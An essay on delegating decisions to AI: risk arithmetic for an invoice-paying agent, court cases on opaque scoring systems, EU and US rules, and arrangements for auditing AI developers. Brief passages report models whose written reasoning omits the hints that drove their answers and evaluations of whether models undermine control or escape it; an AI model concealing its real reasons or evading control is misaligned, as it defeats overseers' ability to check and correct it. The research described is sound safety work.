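| Cost of a hidden failure | Chance per decision at which delegation stops paying |
|---|---|
| £100 | 3 in 100 |
| £1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| £10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| £100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| £1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The agent's ordinary performance is the same in every row. At £100, the firm could tolerate a rather unreliable system. At £1,000,000, it would need about a million clean tests to show that h was low enough, and it has far fewer invoices than that. Its estimate of h is then partly a guess, and a wrong guess can easily cost the firm more than the £3 it saves.

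The table is too strict in one respect, because it treats the bookkeeper as though she never made a disastrous mistake. Fraudsters deceive people as well. If h₁ is the agent's chance of such a failure and h₂ is hers, the condition becomes

(h₁ − h₂) × C < 3

If she would fall for a £100,000 fraud 5 times in 100,000 decisions, the agent could do so almost 8 times in 100,000 and still be worth using. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the harm or benefit of delegation depends on what it replaces, for whom and under what conditions. AI advice can help someone who can't afford a professional, even if a good professional would be better. Similarly, the agent can outperform a builder who does his own invoices at midnight much more easily than it can outperform a careful bookkeeper.

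In another respect the table is too lenient. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1,000,000 as no worse than losing £1 for certain. A firm with £200,000 in the bank would not survive the large loss, so it should accept only a smaller chance of that loss than the table allows, just as people sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

### Weighing an answer instead of obeying it

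So far the choice has been between the agent and the bookkeeper, but she can also use the agent's answer as evidence. Lange contrasts two ways of doing so. A "preemptionist" replaces her own reasons with the verdict of a system that is more reliable than she is. The argument for this is its track record: if the system is right more often, mixing in her own opinion will on balance make the result worse. Lange replies that people easily mistake a good average for infallibility, that AI systems show no hesitation to warn them, and that a user who drops her own reasons may get only a bare verdict in exchange. He would have users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. By default they follow a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but they withhold or reconsider their deference if

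- the question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- they have a reason of their own that the system probably did not consider.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent approves 99 percent of genuine invoices and 5 percent of fake ones. An invoice for £20,000 arrives with new bank details, and the agent approves it. The bookkeeper has heard that criminals broke into this vendor's email last week, which leaves her thinking that the invoice is as likely to be fake as genuine. After the agent's approval, the probability that it is genuine is

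(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95 percent

The approval rightly lowered her estimate of the risk by a lot. But a 5 percent chance of losing £20,000 is still an expected loss of £1,000, and a phone call to the vendor costs almost nothing. A preemptionist would have paid without calling. The calculation assumes that the agent is as good at catching this kind of fraud as other kinds, and that its evidence is independent of hers. If both had only noticed that the logo looked right, she would be counting the logo twice. For the same reason, a second model's agreement with the first should reassure her only a little.

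Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet his conditions for deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close after rigorous clinical validation. He considers opaque training data a legitimate reason for distrust. This is consistent with basing trust on reliability, because a user who doesn't know what the data covered has more trouble telling which questions lie outside a system's competence.

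His approach is hard to combine with full delegation, since it needs a person with the time and information to judge the individual case. The firm could use software to check for three of Lange's warning signs and pass on any invoice that comes from an untested vendor, is of a type the agent often gets wrong, or lists an account number that differs from the one on file. But the software would not have access to what the bookkeeper heard about a break-in. Decisions that often depend on such knowledge are poor candidates for delegation, even if the agent performs very well on average.

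The strong version of the argument fails for a firm that risks only its own money, because it would rule out relying on the bookkeeper and the surgeon as well as the agent, and would forbid delegation even where the firm has good evidence that it would lose less money that way. The weak version holds, and it is stricter than the comparison with doctors suggests, because models make the same mistakes as one another and often nobody is accountable for them. The firm may delegate a defined class of decisions if it has evidence that the agent does better than whoever would otherwise decide, and if it can credibly limit the losses from a hidden failure. Coding repeat invoices meets that test, but choosing a main subcontractor does not. Nor does a general instruction to run the firm's finances, which is close to the universal delegation that only near-perfect alignment could justify.

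## When the decision falls on someone else

So far the building firm has paid for all its agent's mistakes, and the plasterer has always been paid on time. Suppose instead that a late payment has put him behind with his rent, and he applies for housing benefit from his city, which uses a language model to decide claims. Using the model saves the city staff time, but he bears the consequences of its mistakes. He did not agree to that risk, he can't take his claim to another city, and he may not find out that a model was involved until it has refused his claim.

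A good track record protects him less than it protected the firm. Imagine that caseworkers wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year and the model wrongly refuses only 500. The number who stay wrongly refused also depends on appeals:

lasting errors = wrong refusals × (1 − share who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

Suppose caseworkers wrongly deny 1,000 people money they are owed, and a model wrongly denies 500. If the caseworkers give reasons that people can check, perhaps 60 percent appeal and 90 percent of those win, which leaves 460 people without the money. If the model gives no reasons, perhaps 10 percent appeal and half of those win, which leaves 475. These figures are invented, but they show how a system that makes half as many mistakes can still leave more people without money they are owed.

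### What officials owe the people they decide about

Due process in American constitutional law normally requires the government to tell a person why it is taking away something they have a right to, and to give them a fair chance to answer before it does. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how software can erode this protection. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that Colorado used to decide claims for welfare, food stamps and Medicaid. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The programmers had in effect changed the law without the public notice that a new rule requires, and claimants could not see which rule was wrong.

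Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted agencies to publish the source code, and officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Her proposals suit software that applies written rules. A city could log everything its language model read and wrote about the plasterer, but the log would not list the rules the model applied.

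Citron's argument is mostly about preventing and correcting errors. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that people with power over others owe explanations even when they make good decisions. He holds that power must not only serve a worthwhile purpose but also be exercised by the right people, through a proper procedure. Ordinary, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that the people and the procedure are the right ones, and they can't if the powerful are unable to explain how they decide. The explanation is therefore due to the public as well as to the person affected. On this view, the city could publish a very low error rate and still owe its citizens an explanation of what counts against a claimant.

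One could reply that human officials don't meet this standard either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Officials can be inconsistent as well as mistaken about their reasons. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88 percent.

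Accurate software could treat people more equally than judges do. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), compared New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with a program's predictions. In their simulation, following the program could have cut jailing by up to 42 percent without raising crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The duty to give reasons does serious harm if people are wrongly jailed because officials prefer their own judgement.

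An official's stated reasons may not be the real ones, as the reply says, but they are still useful because they commit the official to claims that somebody else can test. If a caseworker writes that the plasterer earns too much, he can dispute this with his bank statements, whatever her actual motive was. Consistency helps only if the rule is a good one, and a claimant needs some way to show when it is not. The courts have mostly dealt with this problem in cases about much simpler software.

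### Teachers in Houston

From 2011 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with a statistical model from SAS, a software company. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty:

index = teacher's score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers would fall below −2 by bad luck in a typical year. For several years, the student results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

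*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how SAS kept its method for scoring teachers secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores, and it admitted that teachers who tried to reproduce their own would fail. The teachers' expert had much better access and also failed. The district would not promptly correct a mistake even when somebody found one, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's scores.

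The district asked the court to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected most of them, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". But he let the claim about fair procedure go ahead. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested. The Houston teachers similarly had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The different rulings support treating the quality of the scores and the teachers' ability to check them as separate questions.

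The ruling did not order SAS to disclose anything. Smith wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The ruling was not a final judgment against the district, which settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them.

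### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis had less success with a similar argument. Wisconsin prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin compared with three short rules. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

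In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a COMPAS score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could have corrected any wrong answers, though he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

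The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes them must warn the judge that

- the company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on people in Wisconsin;
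- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings are sensible but hard to act on. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be too high, but not by how much, or whether it is too high for this defendant. The evidence the court reviewed was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study gave COMPAS's general scale a value of 0.70, which on the usual measure means that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender 70 percent of the time. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the result but added that judges who consider such tools must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That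 would give a defendant something to challenge on appeal, although the score would remain unexplained.

### Two refusals of credit

European law gives people more specific rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

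A German case tested who has to provide that information. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to list the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. According to the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, the German court that first heard the case saw a gap. If only the lender decides, the agency does not have to explain the score, and the lender can't because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

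The CJEU closed the gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it was important that a low score almost always led to refusal, so a lender could not get round the law by adding a person who nearly always follows the score. A similar gap could open between a city that uses a language model and the provider that runs it. The ruling does not settle that case, because SCHUFA calculated its own score for OQ, whereas the city would write its own instructions and ask the model to apply them.

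The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a good explanation contains. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The assessor had told her that her credit standing was very good and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which looked inconsistent with the profile that led to the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

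The CJEU held that people like CK have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because most people would not understand either. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The CJEU's ruling is much more demanding than the Wisconsin ruling, which left the weights secret from both the judge and the defendant.

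### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, people went to prison because courts relied on figures from an accounting program. From 1999 the Post Office required sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them itself. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon.

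Sub-postmasters using Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could see a shortfall on the screen but not any software fault that caused it. In 2007 Lee Castleton, representing himself, lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000 and became liable for £321,000 in legal costs. The High Court found in 2019 that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024.

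A rule of evidence made this easier. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to prove this, but Parliament abolished the requirement because it seemed needlessly burdensome. Afterwards a defendant had to produce some sign of a fault, and the best evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption for software-generated evidence, rather than for routine digital material such as text messages. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

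The presumption is even less suited to language models than it was to Horizon. An accounting program that adds up wrongly has a fault that an engineer can in principle find. A language model can run exactly as its developer built it and still invent a figure, so evidence that it was "working properly" would be little help in deciding whether the figure was true.

### When a language model writes the reasons

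None of these cases involved a language model. Horizon was an ordinary accounting system, and the other programs turned records about a person into a score. Their owners could have explained the calculation, or at least let an expert examine it, but chose not to. A court can deal with that secrecy by ordering disclosure or forbidding the use of the program, but it can't make a provider disclose an explanation of a language model's decision if nobody has one.

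A language model creates a further difficulty because it can produce reasons that look as if a careful official wrote them. In *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Pesch (2025) considers two ways an authority could use one to handle building permit applications. In the first, a separate component decides whether to grant the permit and the model only words the decision. In the second, the model writes the whole text and so also decides the application. In both, an official reviews the draft before issuing it.

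If the separate component applies written rules, an official can compare the model's text with the rule that was used, but the second design doesn't allow this check. German law requires authorities to give reasons for written decisions so that the person can respond and a court can review them. Pesch points out that legal reasons form a chain of causes. For example, a regulator fines a company because it had no valid consent, and the consent was invalid because the company had ticked the box in advance. A language model can write such a chain, but it works from statistical relationships between words, and nobody can trace with certainty how one part of the file led to one part of the answer.

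The order of the text matters too. If the model writes "refused" first and its reasons afterwards, it picks the reasons according to

P(reasons | file, "refused")

Reasons written after a decision can't have influenced it. A model that reasons first can be influenced by its reasoning, but may still leave out a factor that changed the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. Both experiments used older models and questions with known answers, so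 we can't infer much from the rates about benefit claims today, but the results show that a plausible explanation is not good evidence of what caused the answer.

A city could get better evidence by rerunning the plasterer's claim with one detail changed, much as the CJEU suggested for credit scores:

effect of a detail = P(refuse | actual file) − P(refuse | file with the detail changed)

Suppose the model refuses the actual claim in 180 of 200 runs, but in only 60 of 200 when the file shows no savings. His savings raise the refusal rate by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so he knows what to dispute. The city could also test changing his surname, which might matter even though the stated reasons never mention it. These tests don't require access to the weights, but they do require the same version of the model that made the decision, and they find only the influences that somebody thinks of testing. It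 is also unclear whether a court would accept the results as "the procedure and principles actually applied", since the city would be reporting how the model reacts, not a principle that it follows.

This doesn't rule out an authority using reasons drafted by a model. Judges sign opinions that their clerks wrote, and the plasterer needs a correct decision that someone is prepared to defend with facts he can check. Pesch thinks authorities can meet their duty with such drafts in some circumstances, and stresses the need for human oversight. A separate problem is that officials who review drafts all day might not notice a bad one.

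### Governments that already use these systems

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, described one case in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to mark contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. His program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

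The program marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia admitted there were mistakes and said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so it isn't clear how many cancellations resulted from the model's errors. That uncertainty is a problem for a contractor who wants to appeal, because they would need to know whether to dispute an official's judgement or a misread price.

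In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a "minister" who would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. The announcement did not explain what human oversight Diella would have or how the government would prevent manipulation. That December, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations were not about the software, but they show why replacing officials with a model doesn't remove corruption, since people still write the model's instructions and choose its inputs. There seems to be no published comparison of tenders with and without Diella, so its effect on corruption is unknown.

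The US Transportation Department is considering letting AI agents carry out some tasks without a person controlling each step, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. Its motor carrier agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that many fraudulent haulage companies escape them. Ankur Saini, a senior technology official at the department, would let agents request documents from carriers and take over other low-risk tasks. He argues that otherwise the human "will always be your limiting factor". He also said that the government has to be able to explain its decisions, and that agencies could hand over only the benign ones. The department has not adopted this as a plan, and there are no results to judge. A good record with document requests would not justify letting agents suspend carriers, because a mistaken suspension could put a haulier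 out of business, while a mistaken request would take up an afternoon.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important choices come before any single decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a machine-learning model to produce risk scores for child welfare screening. Officials who review such outputs may never see the assumptions and weightings behind them. Santoro therefore wants elected officials to decide openly what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it must hand a decision to a person. His main illustration is an imaginary city, so it is not evidence of how often such systems do harm, but it does show a kind of error that appeals can't fix. If the plasterer's city instructs its model to keep spending down, every refusal may follow that instruction correctly, so he would need to challenge the instruction itself.

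### What European deployers will have to do

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers as well as developers. It treats many uses in public benefits, credit scoring, recruitment, policing and life and health insurance as high-risk. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
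- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, where they control it;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
- tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about them.

Before using such a system, public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, as must companies that use one for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

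Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a human played a real part. But it applies only if the system counts as high-risk, so people may not be able to use it effectively until the postponed rules apply.

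In an EU city, the plasterer could already use the GDPR if the model had refused his claim by itself, or if a caseworker had relied heavily on its verdict. If the caseworker had weighed the file properly and used the model's draft as one consideration, he would have to rely on officials' ordinary duty to give reasons. He might then receive a clear letter without learning that a language model had drafted it.

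## Having independent bodies inspect on the public's behalf

The plasterer can't inspect the model that helped to decide his benefit claim, but he doesn't inspect the planes he flies in either. An aviation authority approves each aircraft design before an airline can use it. Regulators read a new medicine's trial results before doctors can prescribe it, and outside accountants check a company's books for its lenders. In each case, someone competent and independent inspects on behalf of people who can't, and someone is liable if things go wrong. A similar arrangement for language models could address much of the worry behind the control principle without users having to inspect anything themselves.

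An inspection of this kind needs

- access to whatever could reveal a fault, including things the company would rather not show;
- independence, so that inspectors lose nothing by reporting bad news;
- a standard that a product can fail;
- new checks when the product changes;
- consequences for a company that fails, and for an inspector who hides a fault.

Inspection has sometimes fallen short even in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development, and some officials who had assessed an earlier version didn't know about the change.

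An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecking together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

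### A plan for auditing developers

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit co-founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has a detailed plan for auditing the developers of the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best outside testing today, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The Decoder reports that this would be "treaty-grade" assurance.

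Suppose OpenAI claimed that it had removed certain weapons texts from its training data. A level 1 auditor might question the model about weapons and read OpenAI's description of the filter. A level 2 auditor might also see the filter's records and interview the engineers who ran it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally impossible for now. A high level means only that the auditor's conclusion is dependable, and the auditor could conclude that the safeguards are poor.

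The plan also addresses most of the other requirements. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. They would conduct periodic deep reviews, add reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automatically monitor things that change quickly. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The group would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before joining a company they had audited, and it calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

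### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is sound because the model mainly responsible for the breach was one that OpenAI used only internally.

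On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's six people have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and they ordinarily can't see the models' architecture. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

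OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so that work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

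OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the limits on Apollo's team:

- it can investigate only agreed claims about particular models and periods;
- it can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names;
- OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable;
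- Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes to support them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He is right if the promise was employee-level access, since employees can normally choose which colleagues they talk to. But Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers of its report should at least be able to judge how much it could see.

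Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will find it harder to learn which problems to ask about, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

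Small teams will miss things too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of examined process behind them. More basically, regulators send banks their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. According to CNBC, nobody has settled how to fund such evaluators, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the funding arrangement could affect what they report.

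### What governments require

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

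Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which makes the building firm's payables agent, is not one of them.

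Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in October, create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't in itself give competent ones access to what they need to inspect.

Congress may still change what the states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits and other safeguards from the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original text would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party audits. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. The bill lapses if Congress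 doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model without the provider's invitation or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code, fine a provider that refuses, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports.

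Article 43 of the Act lets providers of AI for social benefits and credit assess their own systems, so an inspector may never have looked at the system that a city buys to decide the plasterer's claim. Fortune therefore overstates the protection when it says that AI for high-risk uses such as loans and social benefits must pass an external "conformity assessment".

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the inspector | What the company opens | What the public gets |
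|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Under way, voluntary | Anthropic | Most of what its own risk assessors see | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agreed as pilots, voluntary | OpenAI | Material relevant to agreed questions | Conclusions, with limits on the evidence |
| White House accord | Signed, auditors due by 31 December | Each company | Its controls and monitoring | No promise of a published report |
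| EU AI Office | Legal powers in use since 2 August | The AI Office | Documents, model and source code, on demand | No duty to publish an evaluation |

The AI Office is the strongest of the four on independence and consequences. Anthropic's arrangement is probably the best for day-to-day access and for what the public learns, but Anthropic could end it. All four concentrate on developers and on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. Even if METR published an entirely favourable report on an OpenAI model, the building firm would still not know whether the payables agent reads due dates correctly.

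### Faults that lie between companies

An invoice agent can also fail when every company in the chain has done its part properly. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to make a reasonable attempt when information is missing. To save money, Microsoft's software passes on only the first 2,000 words of a long email thread. The building firm lets the agent pay known vendors up to £500. If a vendor writes at the bottom of a long thread that its old bank account is closed, the warning never reaches the agent, which sends the money to that account. Auditors who inspected the model and the email software separately would find both working as intended.

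Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call such a sequence of interactions a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies her as being in crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The result is a formal report about ordinary stress. Such faults are hard to trace because each company can usually see only the components it manages, and no one sees the whole chain.

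Testing the finished product can reveal that it fails without showing which company should repair it. Testing every combination of settings is rarely possible. A product with only 20 components, each with two settings, has about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow data from one company's component to the next, but they present this mainly as a research programme. Agents that choose their own tools make the data harder to follow because the chain of components may differ from one task to the next.

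AVERI's plan deliberately leaves this gap open by not discussing audits of companies that only deploy other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues argue that improving a model helps everyone who builds on it, and that nobody could fully trust an audit of a deployer unless someone had also audited the developer. They accept that high-risk uses also need separate checks. For the plasterer, those checks would have to cover the city's own instructions to the model.

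### Making the provider pay

Liability can work even where inspection misses the fault, because a company that pays for failures has a reason to look for them. A provider that thinks only of money will buy a safeguard if

s × (losses the safeguard prevents) > cost of the safeguard

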